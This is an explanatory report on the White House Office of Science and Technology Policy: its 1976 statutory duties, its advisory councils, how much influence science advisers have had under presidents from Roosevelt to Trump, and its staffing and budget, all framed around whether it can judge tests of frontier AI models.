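# The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Its Technical Capacity on Frontier AI

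## What is the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and what is it asked to do?

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a small White House office that advises the president on science and technology. Congress founded it in 1976. Its director helps the president set priorities for federal research, coordinates the agencies that fund that research, and explains the technical side of questions that reach the president. Artificial intelligence now ranks high among those questions. The White House page *Office of Science and Technology Policy* lists AI first among the technologies on which the director leads, ahead of quantum information science and biotechnology. People now look to the office to judge how dangerous a new AI model is, a task Congress could hardly have foreseen in 1976. Whether OSTP can do this credibly depends first on what kind of office it is.

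OSTP is part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work directly for the president. The Executive Office also includes the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which draws up the president's budget, the Council of Economic Advisers, and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

### The duties in the 1976 Act

Congress founded the office through the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976*. The act gives the director one "primary function", to provide advice on the scientific and technical aspects of issues that need attention at the highest levels of government. It also lists four more specific duties: to advise the president on matters of national concern such as the economy, health and national security; appraise the quality of the federal research effort; help OMB review the research budgets of all the agencies;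 and assist the president in coordinating their programs. The director advises the National Security Council on science and technology only when the council asks.

Congress explained elsewhere in the Act that it wanted such a body close to the president because some policies depend on an accurate assessment of complicated technology. The president should have "independent, expert judgment" available for those policies. Congress did not specify what the advice should be independent of. It probably meant the agencies and outside interests with a stake in the answer, rather than the president, who appoints the director.

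*The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Blevins 2023), divides OSTP's yearly budget work into four steps. First, OSTP asks the agencies for their research priorities and, with OMB, issues a memorandum setting out the administration's priorities. Second, the agencies write their budgets with OSTP's advice and send the proposals to OMB without OSTP reviewing them first. Third, OSTP and OMB review the proposals, and OSTP gives the agencies feedback during negotiations. Fourth, the president, the OMB director and the cabinet make the final decisions, so OSTP can argue for more money for AI testing elsewhere in government but cannot grant it.

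Coordination works in much the same way. The director helps the president lead the agencies but has no authority to command them. Much of the work is informal. Blevins describes OSTP as a sounding board for agency executives that also helps settle disputes over which agency should lead on a subject.

### Director and science adviser

Congress created the post of OSTP director, which requires Senate confirmation. People often call the director the president's science adviser, but the adviser's formal title, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, is separate, and Congress did not create it. The president may give that title to the director, to somebody else or to nobody, and Congress cannot force the choice. George W. Bush, for example, never gave it to his director, John Marburger.

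People with the title of assistant to the president generally have more access to the president than other White House staff do, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*. The title also brings a degree of confidentiality. Congress can require the OSTP director to testify, but an assistant to the president may decline, citing the separation of powers or executive privilege, the president's claim to keep internal advice private. The Justice Department has argued that the president's immediate advisers have absolute immunity from being compelled to testify before Congress. Several congressional committees have rejected that argument, and Blevins notes that the only court to address it directly has also rejected it. It remains unsettled whether Congress can compel testimony from someone who holds both posts.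 The answer may depend on the subject of the testimony and the capacity in which the person would give it.

Records requests are similarly divided. OSTP answers requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public ask for government records, but it does not handle requests for the White House Office, the separate part of the Executive Office where the president's own aides work. OSTP received 239 requests in fiscal year 2025, according to its *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report*.

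When the advice concerns a dangerous AI model, this confidentiality lets a science adviser tell the president a company's trade secrets, or a finding that embarrasses the administration, without expecting to repeat it at a hearing the following week. It also leaves outsiders little chance of learning whether the advice was any good.

Michael Kratsios is both director of OSTP and assistant to the president. The Senate confirmed him as director on March 25, 2025, by 74 votes to 25, according to Axios's *Michael Kratsios confirmed to lead OSTP* (2025). He came from Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and had been U.S. chief technology officer in the first Trump administration. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper for a July hearing, listed him under both titles. A photograph with Donovan's *What's Really Behind the Science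 Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (2026) also identifies him by both titles, at a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI that September.

He is not the president's only AI adviser, since presidents can appoint others in parallel. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026.

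### The two councils

Most of OSTP's coordinating goes through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which Bill Clinton created in 1993 by *Executive Order 12881*. The president chairs it, and its members include the vice president, the secretaries of the main research-funding departments and the heads of agencies such as NASA. Blevins reports that the president and cabinet members rarely attend its meetings. OSTP staff and civil servants on loan from other agencies do the work in committees and working groups with their agency counterparts. The council has no appropriation of its own and relies on staff and money from participating agencies (Blevins and Roan, 2023, *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*).

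Clinton's order gives the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the science adviser's title, a seat on the council and the power to convene it at the president's direction. The order does not mention the OSTP director. Presidents have let directors run the council anyway, and Kelvin Droegemeier did so in the first Trump administration without holding the assistant's title. Kratsios holds both titles, so his authority to run the council is clearer.

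Clinton also told every executive agency to give the council the information and assistance it requests, as far as the law permits. The 1976 Act doesn't require agencies to give the director information, but only says they are "authorized to furnish" it. This difference could matter a good deal for AI. When the AI testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests a model, the council can cite a presidential order when it asks for the results, provided no law prevents the center from sharing them.

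The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) brings in people from outside government. Donald Trump re-created it in January 2025 through the order *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). It has up to 24 members, and its co-chairs are the science adviser and the White House's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. Members serve without pay, and the Energy Department covers the costs. PCAST may set up technical subgroups in consultation with the co-chairs. The co-chairs may request scientific and technical information from agencies and seek security clearances for members, so PCAST could in principle study classified test results. Trump set it up to last two years, and a further order continued it in September 2025, according to a note by the editors of the Federal Register.

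People may not trust PCAST's verdict on a new AI model. The White House announced the first 13 appointments in March 2026, in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, and Scientific American reported that all but one were technology executives. They include Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds AI models, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to run them. They know the industry from the inside, but they also stand to gain or lose a great deal from what the government decides about it, which is hard to reconcile with the independent judgment that Congress had in mind.

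### What the office is not

OSTP issues policy documents but is not a regulator. Title II of the 1976 Act, which establishes the office, gives it no power to license a product, block its release or fine a company. The White House's *Science* page lists six current memoranda, on subjects ranging from research priorities for fiscal year 2028 to screening orders for synthetic DNA. One concerns "adversarial distillation", in which a rival copies much of an American AI model's ability by training another model on its outputs.

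The office is not a laboratory either. Title II does not give the director a duty to test products or a power to demand information from companies. The director's duty to "evaluate" concerns the scale, quality and effectiveness of the federal research effort. The director may hold hearings around the country to learn what people think about national needs, but Title II gives the director no power to summon witnesses.

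The OSTP director must gather "timely and authoritative information" about significant developments in technology and determine whether they affect national goals. The director must also start studies, including technology assessments, that compare the costs and benefits of different ways to deal with a problem. A capable staff can do both tasks by analyzing other people's data. The director may sign contracts for "studies, analyses, and other services" with public agencies or private organizations, and may use the equipment, staff and information of outside bodies "with their consent".

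Although OSTP has no duty to test AI models, the president could tell it to arrange tests, because Congress let the president assign the director other functions. The director could then pay a university or a specialist firm to run them. Money would be an obstacle, since the office's whole appropriation is about $8 million a year. Access would be another, because a company could refuse to hand over its model unless some other agency had the power to require it. The later laws that Blevins and Roan discuss, on quantum science, AI and other fields, do not change this. They gave OSTP and the NSTC more work in planning and coordinating research.

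### Frontier models, evaluations and three abilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and help plan a chemistry experiment, whereas many older systems did a single job, such as reading X-rays. A model is no longer at the frontier once better models overtake it, so whoever evaluates frontier models has to keep starting again with new ones.

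An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards stop it from helping with harmful requests. Under the administration's budget request, as quoted by the House Science Committee, NIST's testing center is to evaluate American and foreign systems for their "performance capabilities, vulnerabilities, and national security threats".

Suppose a company tells the White House it will release a new model in three weeks. The president might ask whether the model would let a small criminal gang shut down a hospital's computers when the gang could not have done so before. A sound answer draws on three abilities, and an institution can have one without the others.

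The most demanding task is running tests. Testers would have to build a mock hospital network, have the model try to break in, and record how far it gets with and without its safeguards. They would need access to the model, enough computing power, and people who know how real attackers operate.

Checking tests that others have run is a separate ability from running them. The company will probably have done some testing already and have a report to show. Judging that report takes little equipment but much of the same knowledge as running the tests. A reassuring result means very little if the test was weak, so the reader has to check whether the mock network resembled a real hospital's, whether the testers gave the model enough time and the right tools, and whether the gang could have done as well with software already on the market.

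An adviser then has to turn the results into advice. If the model broke into three out of ten mock networks, for example, the president could not do much with that figure alone. The president would have to choose between asking the company to wait, warning hospitals, giving defenders early access to the model, or letting the release go ahead. The adviser would have to explain how worrying the result is, how confident the testers are in it, and what the downsides of each option are.

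Congress explicitly gave the director the job of advising. Checking other people's tests of AI models fits comfortably within the "analysis and judgment" that Congress expects of the office, although nobody in 1976 had such models in mind. The Act does not list running tests among the office's duties. OSTP can give useful advice without running them, but the director or someone on the staff must be able to tell a good test from a bad one. Otherwise, OSTP can only repeat the conclusions of whoever did the testing, which in the hospital example is the company that wants to sell the model.

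## How much influence has the office had under different presidents?

A science adviser's ability to tell a good test from a bad one is little help if the president doesn't ask for advice before deciding. OSTP's influence has varied a great deal from one president to the next, and people usually explain the difference in one of two ways. Some attribute it to access. Physics Today's *How important is the White House science adviser* reports that when George W. Bush nominated John Marburger in 2001, earlier science advisers stressed that direct contact with the president was critical. It lets the adviser discuss policy with the president, and it makes civil servants elsewhere in government take the adviser seriously. Others think influence comes from having staff who know things nobody else in the White House knows, and from having a required role in decisions.

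### Before the 1976 Act

Franklin Roosevelt set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development in 1941 and put the engineer Vannevar Bush in charge. Bush reported directly to the president and ran his own research program, paying universities and companies to develop weapons. No later adviser has had both. In November 1944 Roosevelt asked him how the country could use its wartime research organization in peacetime. Bush replied in July 1945 with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which urged the federal government to take responsibility for creating new scientific knowledge and training young scientists. The Congressional Research Service noted in a 2012 history of OSTP that experts widely regard the report as the foundation of American science policy.

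Harry Truman's arrangement was much weaker. In 1951 he named Oliver Buckley, an engineer from Bell Labs, as the first official science adviser, according to Physics Today's *A new member of the science adviser fraternity*. Buckley chaired a Science Advisory Committee within the Office of Defense Mobilization. *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* (Pielke and Klein, 2009), a history that draws on interviews with seven advisers, reports that some members thought it a "good-for-nothing committee" because Truman neglected it. In 1950, leading scientists had told a White House consultant that there was no point in building anything more ambitious until a crisis came.

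As late as 1957, Dwight Eisenhower told a questioner that he hadn't thought about putting a scientist in a policy job at the White House. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4 of that year created a crisis, and within weeks Eisenhower had moved the committee into the White House and made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), his special assistant for science and technology. He promised Killian access to information throughout the government, which was more access than Congress gave the OSTP director in 1976. The historian Gregg Herken told PBS (2008) that the science adviser was then "almost co-equal with the national security adviser".

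Killian had trained in management, not science, and he depended on the committee's members for technical judgment. His standing came from Eisenhower, who badly needed to show the public that he was responding to Sputnik.

Scientists did not always get a fair hearing under Eisenhower either. Earlier in his presidency, the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, tested a battery additive called AD-X2 and found that it did not perform as advertised. Under pressure from the company owner's friends in Congress, the bureau repeated the test and got the same result. The secretary of commerce, who thought the market should judge such products, fired the bureau's director, then reinstated him after a public outcry and congressional hearings. Pielke and Klein use the story to challenge the idea of a golden age. It also shows that an agency can still need political protection when its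 test results are sound.

John F. Kennedy gave the adviser an office, the Office of Science and Technology, in 1962. Donald Hornig, who ran it for Lyndon Johnson, told Pielke and Klein that he knew of no time when the president had asked him to settle a scientific question. He said that science in government, like economics, enters into many decisions without being their subject.

Richard Nixon's adviser Edward David had a harder time. Nixon once told him to cut off all federal money to MIT because he disliked the political positions of its president, Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's adviser and David's own thesis supervisor. John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest aides, suggested that David do nothing, and the matter went away. David had more success with the Apollo program. Political staff worried that an accident on Apollo 17, due to launch about a month before the 1972 election,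 would lose Nixon votes, and the White House was considering canceling the last two missions. David argued in a memo that the nation had already bought everything for the trips except the fuel, and he suggested postponing Apollo 17 until December. Both missions flew, but the scientific case probably would not have been enough without the postponement, which solved the political problem.

In 1973 Nixon abolished the office. The National Science Foundation (NSF) took over its civilian work and the National Security Council its security work. Nixon also accepted the resignations of his outside science advisers and appointed nobody to replace them.

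Gerald Ford restored science advice to the White House through legislation rather than an executive order. On May 11, 1976, he signed the act that created OSTP, and H. Guyford Stever, who had been advising him from the NSF, became its first director. A president can still ignore the office but can no longer abolish it with a reorganization plan of the kind Nixon used.

### Directors and their deputies

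Two rough signs of a president's interest are how soon the office gets a director and how many associate directors the Senate confirms. The 1976 Act allows up to four associate directors at a time. Blevins and Roan counted the confirmations under each president from Jimmy Carter to Joe Biden, up to July 2023.

| President | First director | Approximate wait after inauguration | Assistant to the President? | Associate directors confirmed |
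|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | Frank Press | 4 months | No | 0 |
| Reagan | George Keyworth | 4 months | No | 4 |
| George H. W. Bush | Allan Bromley | 6 months | Yes | 6 |
| Clinton | John Gibbons | Under 1 month | Yes | 10 |
| George W. Bush | John Marburger | 9 months | No | 3 |
| Obama | John Holdren | 2 months | Yes | 5 |
| Trump, first term | Kelvin Droegemeier | Almost 2 years | No | 1 |
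| Biden | Eric Lander | 4 months | Yes | 0 by July 2023 |

Bill Clinton's ten confirmations reflect turnover in four posts over eight years. The office had four confirmed associate directors at once for only about five of its first 45 years, all between 1991 and 1999. Presidents have often preferred deputies who do not need Senate confirmation, and the Senate has sometimes not confirmed the people they nominated. Barack Obama made 11 nominations, which may count some people twice, and the Senate confirmed five.

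### Carter overrules his adviser

Carter's political staff wanted him to commit the country to getting 20 percent of its energy from renewable sources by 2000. They urged Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, to support the goal because they feared that Carter would reject it if Press disagreed, so Press evidently had some influence. Press and his staff told Carter that they thought the goal was laudable but unachievable, but Carter adopted it anyway.

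Press later recalled that on this and several other occasions Carter agreed with his technical evaluation but took another course for political reasons. Press thought that reasonable for a president, and it is hard to fault the advice. Carter knew what his experts thought before he chose. Press did not change the decision here, but he had a good deal of influence if that includes making sure the president understands the technical position.

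### Reagan and missile defense

George Keyworth, a physicist from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, arrived in May 1981. Some of Ronald Reagan's advisers had doubted that the White House needed anyone in the job. Keyworth (2006) recalled in *Policy, Politics and Science in The White House* that they thought Congress had created OSTP to represent its own interests and those of scientists. They were persuaded by the argument that a White House without its own experts would depend on the agencies, which might not share the president's priorities. That summer, Keyworth told a meeting of scientists that nothing in his job required him to represent them. When he left, *Physics Today* judged that he had reversed the adviser's traditional role.

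Reagan first tested Keyworth by asking whether "Stealth" technology, which makes planes hard to detect by radar, worked and would continue to work. Advisers were urging the president to commit about $100 billion to it. Keyworth began to answer, realized he would have no chance to revise his guess, and asked for time. During the several months he took, his staff built up real knowledge of secret defense technology, and he became a regular at the small meetings where Reagan discussed national security.

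On March 23, 1983, Reagan announced on television the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program whose ultimate goal was to eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. He disliked relying on the threat of retaliation to prevent a nuclear attack and had been interested in missile defense since the 1960s. Critics called the plan "Star Wars", and many scientists considered it far-fetched.

Accounts differ on what Reagan's experts had told him. Keyworth recalled that a classified group of the White House Science Council, his own panel of outside advisers, had found a dramatic change in what defensive technology might do. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* similarly reported at the time that Keyworth's task force had told Reagan the idea seemed technically feasible. John Correll described the panel's recommendations as "lukewarm" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012).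 According to the Potomac Institute's *Sword of Heat*, a study by the council advised against using high-power lasers for missile defense. The panel could have thought the research promising while doubting that lasers would make a usable weapon, so these accounts may conflict less than they seem to. In none of them did the panel propose the program that Reagan announced.

Gil Rye, an Air Force colonel then on the National Security Council staff, recalled in SpaceNews that the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended work on strategic defense to Reagan on February 11, 1983. Reagan told a few aides to prepare a speech in secret. They showed it to Keyworth on March 19, four days before the broadcast, and asked for his help with the scientific community. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* says Keyworth saw it a day earlier and describes a decision made with no real policy debate. White House insiders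 told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that Reagan had avoided the normal channels because he expected the government's experts to reject the plan.

Keyworth maintained that Reagan did ask him for a "go/no-go opinion" on feasibility, and he called it the most momentous and terrifying decision of his life. He gave no date for the request, which Reagan may have made during one of their earlier talks about nuclear strategy. If Reagan asked in the last four days, though, Keyworth did not have enough time to study a new kind of weapon. A "no" would also have meant asking the president to drop the most important part of a televised address that he had largely written himself, which few advisers would find easy.

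Reagan trusted Keyworth in both cases, so access alone cannot explain the difference between the two. On Stealth, Keyworth had months, and the president was waiting for his answer. On missile defense, a handful of other aides controlled how the decision was prepared. Keyworth did not mind much, because he thought his job was to say what was technically possible and Reagan's was to weigh the risks and benefits. George Shultz, the secretary of state, complained in his memoirs that Reagan had relied on Keyworth too heavily.

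After the speech Keyworth became, in his own words, "a single-issue Science Advisor". He traveled to allied capitals to tell their leaders that the program was not negotiable, and left most of OSTP's other work to his staff. He probably could not also have given Reagan a detached view of the program's progress. The government spent about $30 billion on the program, and the Clinton administration scaled it back in 1993. Rye attributed the cutback to a reduced threat and to some technologies, mainly space-based ones, that had not matured. He also credited the program with the research behind today's ground-based defenses and with helping to bring down the Soviet Union, a claim historians still dispute.

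Keyworth left at the end of 1985, and OSTP then went about nine months without a confirmed director. Gwynne reports in *Graham on SDI, Competitiveness* that the Senate approved William Graham on October 1, 1986.

### Titles without influence

Allan Bromley, under George H. W. Bush, was the first OSTP director to hold the title of Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, and from 1991 he had a full set of associate directors. He still lost the argument that mattered most to him, over whether the government should help companies develop commercial technology. In 1991 the Wall Street Journal published articles crediting him with moving the administration toward "picking technological winners and losers". The chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House chief of staff and the budget director objected, and Bromley had to issue a statement that the administration had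 no such policy.

Bromley believed colleagues kept him at a distance because the Democratic-controlled Congress could call him to testify as OSTP director. If he was right, the law that made the office permanent also gave presidents a reason to exclude its director from discussions.

Clinton's two directors, John Gibbons and Neal Lane, also held the title of assistant to the president. Lane told Pielke and Klein that he might see Clinton once a week, or not for three weeks, usually to brief him before a speech or an interview. The president's real confidants had worked on his campaign and played cards with him. Lane thought the science was fairly clear that giving clean needles to drug users reduces HIV infection, but Clinton did not support federal funding for such programs.

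George W. Bush took nine months to get a director, John Marburger, in place. He announced his policy on funding stem cell research in August 2001, before the Senate confirmed Marburger. Bush withheld the title of assistant to the president from Marburger, and soon after the attacks of September 11, OSTP's offices moved to a building farther from the White House. Scientists took all this as proof that Marburger did not matter, but by his own account he attended the senior staff meeting every morning, although science seldom came up, and briefed Bush when a decision had a technical side.

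One such decision was whether to go ahead with storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Energy Department prepared the material, and Marburger and his staff reviewed it and went over it with other White House offices. They then gave Bush a range of options, and he decided at the meeting. OSTP checked the Energy Department's case and helped turn it into choices for the president, but did none of the original technical work. People now hope it can do something similar with tests of AI models. In his account, Marburger does not say whether the review changed anything.

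Obama moved faster, and the Senate confirmed John Holdren on March 19, 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Obama gave him both titles. Holdren also co-chaired PCAST, an outside council, and OSTP could point to several of its recommendations that Obama acted on, including an initiative to speed up the manufacture of pandemic flu vaccine.

Being close to the president also brought the office into conflict with Congress. In 2011 Congress barred OSTP from spending money on bilateral work with China. OSTP took part in two official dialogues with China anyway, and the Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that OSTP had broken the law. Congress then cut the office's budget for the following year by nearly a third.

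### The empty chair and the Cabinet seat

In his first term, Donald Trump left the director's post vacant for almost two years. The Senate confirmed Kelvin Droegemeier in January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019). Michael Kratsios, the present director, became the term's only confirmed associate director that August. The number of staff on OSTP's own payroll fell in 2018 to its lowest point in at least 25 years. Some work continued during the vacancy. For example, OSTP had a part in the ocean policy that Trump set out in a June 2018 order.

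Joe Biden, by contrast, became the first president to put the science adviser in the Cabinet. The Senate confirmed his choice, the geneticist Eric Lander, as director in May 2021. Lander resigned in February 2022 after a White House investigation found evidence that he had bullied staff. Biden then split the job between Alondra Nelson, who ran OSTP, and Francis Collins, who advised the president, until the Senate confirmed Arati Prabhakar on September 22, 2022.

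The office issued one of its most far-reaching policies during that gap. In August 2022 Nelson, who was neither a confirmed director nor a member of the Cabinet, told federal agencies to make the results of research they pay for free to read as soon as they are published, and to have plans in force by the end of 2025. Congress had told OSTP to issue uniform guidelines on foreign talent recruitment programs by February 2023, but the office still had not done so that July, when Prabhakar was confirmed and in the Cabinet. One success and one missed deadline don't prove much, but they suggest that a Cabinet seat has little to do with whether the office gets its work done.

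By July 2023, Biden had also not nominated anyone for the office's four associate director posts, which include the chief technology officer. In May, the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the president, had urged him to fill the chief technology officer post immediately so that someone would lead AI policy across the government.

### The budget

OSTP has most consistently influenced research budgets, although the president, the budget director and the Cabinet make the final decisions. Its best chance to shape budgets probably comes when it reviews the agencies' proposals with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), because the requests are written but not yet settled. Blevins notes that OSTP gives its views on priorities when OMB's budget examiners present their work to the OMB director. It gives the most guidance to agencies with large research budgets and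 to programs that involve several agencies. The process can be disrupted, as when late budget negotiations with Congress led the two offices to issue only informal guidance for fiscal year 2013 instead of a joint memorandum on priorities.

Edward David proposed in 1973 that the science office share responsibility for preparing the president's budget, but OMB had little interest. The 1976 Act gave the OSTP director a formal duty to advise on budgets, and every adviser from Keyworth onward told Pielke and Klein how important this work was. They conclude that the adviser has come to coordinate budgets and programs more than shape presidential policy. They also think OSTP has helped keep federal research spending stable or growing for decades, though Congress votes the money and has its own reasons to support research.

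Keyworth was unusually frank about winning budget arguments by earning "points" in the White House. In 1982 his office agreed to defend a plan for basing MX nuclear missiles after the Pentagon and the National Security Council could not agree on who should explain it. Congress rejected the plan, but OSTP gained credit in the White House for taking criticism on the president's behalf. Keyworth used that credit to get more money for basic research, including annual increases of 18 percent for the NSF. By his account, he got the increases because OMB knew he had access to Reagan and to Edwin Meese, the president's counselor, and would take a disagreement to either of them.

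### Access or expertise?

Titles are a poor measure of access. Lane had the title of assistant to the president but could go three weeks without seeing him, while Marburger lacked the title but met with the senior staff every morning. Marburger's chief of staff, Stanley Sokul, thought Cabinet rank would make little difference either. The National Academies recommended in 1988 that the science adviser be an assistant to the president if the president relies on White House staff, and a member of the Cabinet if the president relies on the Cabinet.

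Real access to the president has mattered, as it did for Vannevar Bush, Killian and Keyworth, but it has not guaranteed that the president will follow the advice. Carter heard Press out and overruled him, and many former advisers have admitted that presidents frequently ignored or rejected their advice, according to Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser*. Lane said influence depends on "whether people around the president feel you have something to add". On that view, an adviser needs some expertise to keep that access.

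The case that expertise and control of process give OSTP influence rests on less dramatic episodes, such as the Stealth study, the Yucca Mountain review, Nelson's memorandum and the yearly work on budgets. In each, OSTP had time and a recognized role in the decision. Missile defense shows the weakness of relying on process, since a president who expects the experts to say no can bypass them.

Pielke and Klein offer a third explanation, that the adviser's influence has declined because expertise has spread. About 350 scientists advised the federal government in 1950. By 2003 there were about 8,000, on some 400 committees, and the agencies had many more on their own staffs. Marburger told them that agencies make most technical decisions at levels far below the White House. Pielke and Klein are right that no adviser is likely to regain Killian's position. But the spread of expertise also gives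 a president more experts to choose from, and some of them work for agencies with programs to defend. Reagan's aides saw this in 1981 when they decided they needed a scientist of their own.

Of the two main explanations, access to the president better accounts for the office's influence on decisions that presidents care about personally, because it determines whether the office hears of a choice early enough to study it. For the far larger number of decisions that a president barely notices, capable staff with an established role in the process have often been enough to give the office influence, even when it had no director. A decision about a dangerous AI model could fall into either group, depending on whether the president has already decided what to do about it.

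## How many people and how much money does the office have?

OSTP's influence on the many decisions that a president barely notices depends on its staff. That staff is hard to count because OSTP borrows most of its people from other employers, which usually keep paying them. The White House estimates that the office has 33 posts of its own in fiscal year 2026. In October 2022, OSTP's budget paid for about 40 people at most, but the staff list it published that month had 136 names.

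### Posts on OSTP's own payroll

The government counts OSTP's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the regular hours a full-time employee works in a year, so two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one FTE. The count covers only people OSTP pays from the money Congress gives it.

By this measure the office has always been small. Blevins found a peak of 36 FTEs in the mid-1990s and a low of 19 in 2018, when the director's post was vacant. The number had risen to 26 by fiscal year 2022. The House Science Committee reports 24 for fiscal year 2025 and gives an estimate of 33 for 2026. The administration has also requested 33 for 2027.

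The last two numbers are plans, and OSTP has fallen short of such plans before. The White House estimated 33 FTEs for fiscal year 2022, but the office had 26. It forecast 46 for 2023 and lowered that to 42 a year later. To reach 33 in 2026, OSTP would have to grow by more than a third in a year. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025), a review of how OSTP handles conflicts of interest, put its full-time employees at only 21.

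OSTP is much smaller than OMB, its partner in the yearly budget review. The White House's *Executive Office of the President*, the chapter of the 2027 budget that covers the president's own offices, requests 645 FTEs for OMB, almost 20 for every one at OSTP, though OMB has much broader duties. OSTP also has to spend some of its staff time on administrative work that agencies of any size must do. It reported in 2026 that two staff members work full time on public records requests and that a lawyer spends a good deal of time on them too.

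### Staff on loan

Most of the other people at OSTP are detailees, civil servants on temporary loan from other agencies. A detailee keeps the same job title, grade and pay, and the home agency usually covers the salary. OSTP told the Congressional Research Service in 2012 that it may reimburse agencies but does not have to, because the law that requires some White House offices to do so does not apply to it.

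The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) also lets OSTP borrow people from outside the federal government. These IPA appointees come from state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centers and certain nonprofits. OSTP, their home organization or both may pay them. Commercial companies cannot lend staff under the Act.

OSTP also takes fellows, scientists and engineers who spend about a year in Washington learning how policy works and giving technical advice. Most have recently finished a doctorate. A scientific society or foundation often pays their salaries.

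OSTP gave the Congressional Research Service a full breakdown of its staff as of February 14, 2020, which Blevins and Roan reproduce.

| Category | People | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Political staff | 4 | OSTP |
| Career staff | 21 | OSTP |
| Consultants | 3 | OSTP paid one; two worked unpaid |
| Detailees | 34 | Home agency |
| IPA appointees | 4 | OSTP, the home organization or both |
| Fellows | 5 | Often a scientific society or foundation |
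| Total | 71 | |

Forty-three people, or 61 percent of the office, were detailees, IPA appointees or fellows. Counting only the political and career staff would put the office's size at 25.

OSTP has long relied on borrowed staff. It had about 60 detailees and fellows toward the end of the Clinton administration, and 30 to 40 detailees a year under George W. Bush. Under Barack Obama, the number of borrowed staff of all kinds grew from about 30 to about 70. Blevins and Roan put borrowed staff at more than half of the office under Bush and Donald Trump, and at about two-thirds under Clinton and Obama.

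Blevins and Roan describe the Biden administration's reliance on staff who are not on OSTP's payroll as comparable to that of earlier administrations, but the October 2022 list of 136 names only partly supports this. If OSTP already had the 42 FTEs estimated for fiscal year 2023, the other 94 people made up 69 percent of the office, close to the share under Clinton and Obama. But that fiscal year had only just begun, and Congress did not pass the larger budget until December. If OSTP still had about 26 people on its payroll, the share was 81 percent, well above any that Blevins and Roan report for earlier presidents.

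No current total is public. OSTP's 2026 report on records requests shows that it still has detailees, academic fellows and contractors, but doesn't give numbers. The best clue is the number of confidential financial reports its staff have to file. Federal staff, including those on loan, must file one if their private interests might affect their work. The Office of Government Ethics found that OSTP needed 128 of these reports, although it had only 21 full-time employees. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2022) gives the corresponding figures as 81 reports and 27 employees.

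The 128 is not a headcount. The inspection covered January 2024 to July 2025, so much of it concerned Biden's last year. The number may include some of the 17 outside advisers on committees that OSTP supports, and may leave out interns and junior staff. In 2022, for example, OSTP required a total of 90 public and confidential financial reports, not long before it published its list of 136 people.

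The office may also have shrunk since Biden left. The inspectors wrote that they had examined all the confidential reports for 2025 and counted just 30, but elsewhere in the same document they called the 2025 reports a sample. If 30 was the full number, many borrowed staff left with the old administration and OSTP had not replaced them by the summer of 2025. The current total could therefore be anywhere from a few dozen to more than a hundred. Congress could ask OSTP for a breakdown, which the office typically provided on request under earlier presidents.

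### The budget

Congress gives OSTP a single sum each year and generally does not divide it among activities, so AI has no separate budget. In 2021 dollars, the office's funding fell from $10.6 million in fiscal year 1993 to $5.0 million in 2021, according to Blevins. Congress made the sharpest cut, $2.1 million or 32 percent, in fiscal year 2012, after the dispute over contacts with China. The long decline looks a little worse than it was because the Energy Department took over the cost of PCAST that year.

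Funding then recovered quickly. Congress gave OSTP $6.652 million in 2022, about $1.1 million more than the president had requested, and $7.965 million in 2023. It provided the same amount as in 2023 in both 2025 and 2026, and the administration has requested that amount again for 2027.

If prices rise by 2.5 to 3 percent a year, OSTP's flat budget of $7.965 million will buy 9 to 11 percent less in 2027 than it did in 2023, a loss of $750,000 to $900,000. The White House expects pay and benefits to take about $7 million of the 2027 budget, or very roughly $200,000 for each of the 33 posts. The loss to inflation would therefore equal the pay and benefits of about four people.

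Lack of money does not fully explain OSTP's small staff. In fiscal year 2025, the office had only 24 FTEs but let about $1 million of its funding expire. The change of president in the middle of that year probably contributed, since a new administration takes time to fill posts. Still, OSTP will struggle to persuade Congress that it needs more money if it cannot spend what it has.

After salaries, OSTP expects to have about $1 million left in 2027 for services from outside the government. That is more or less all the director could spend on having an outside body test an AI model, and it also has to cover other contracts. The administration wants $27 million in 2027 for NIST's AI testing center, more than three times OSTP's entire budget.

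Other agencies also pay for much of the coordination that OSTP leads. Several large research programs have their own coordinating offices, which the participating agencies fund. In fiscal year 2020, the climate research office received $8.1 million, while OSTP received $5.5 million. Congress created an equivalent office for AI, the National AI Initiative Office, inside OSTP and expected agencies to contribute to it, but Blevins and Roan found in 2023 that it had no budget. Congress had also told OSTP to submit a yearly estimate of what the AI office needed, but OSTP left the estimate out of the budget material for fiscal year 2023.

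### The Science and Technology Policy Institute

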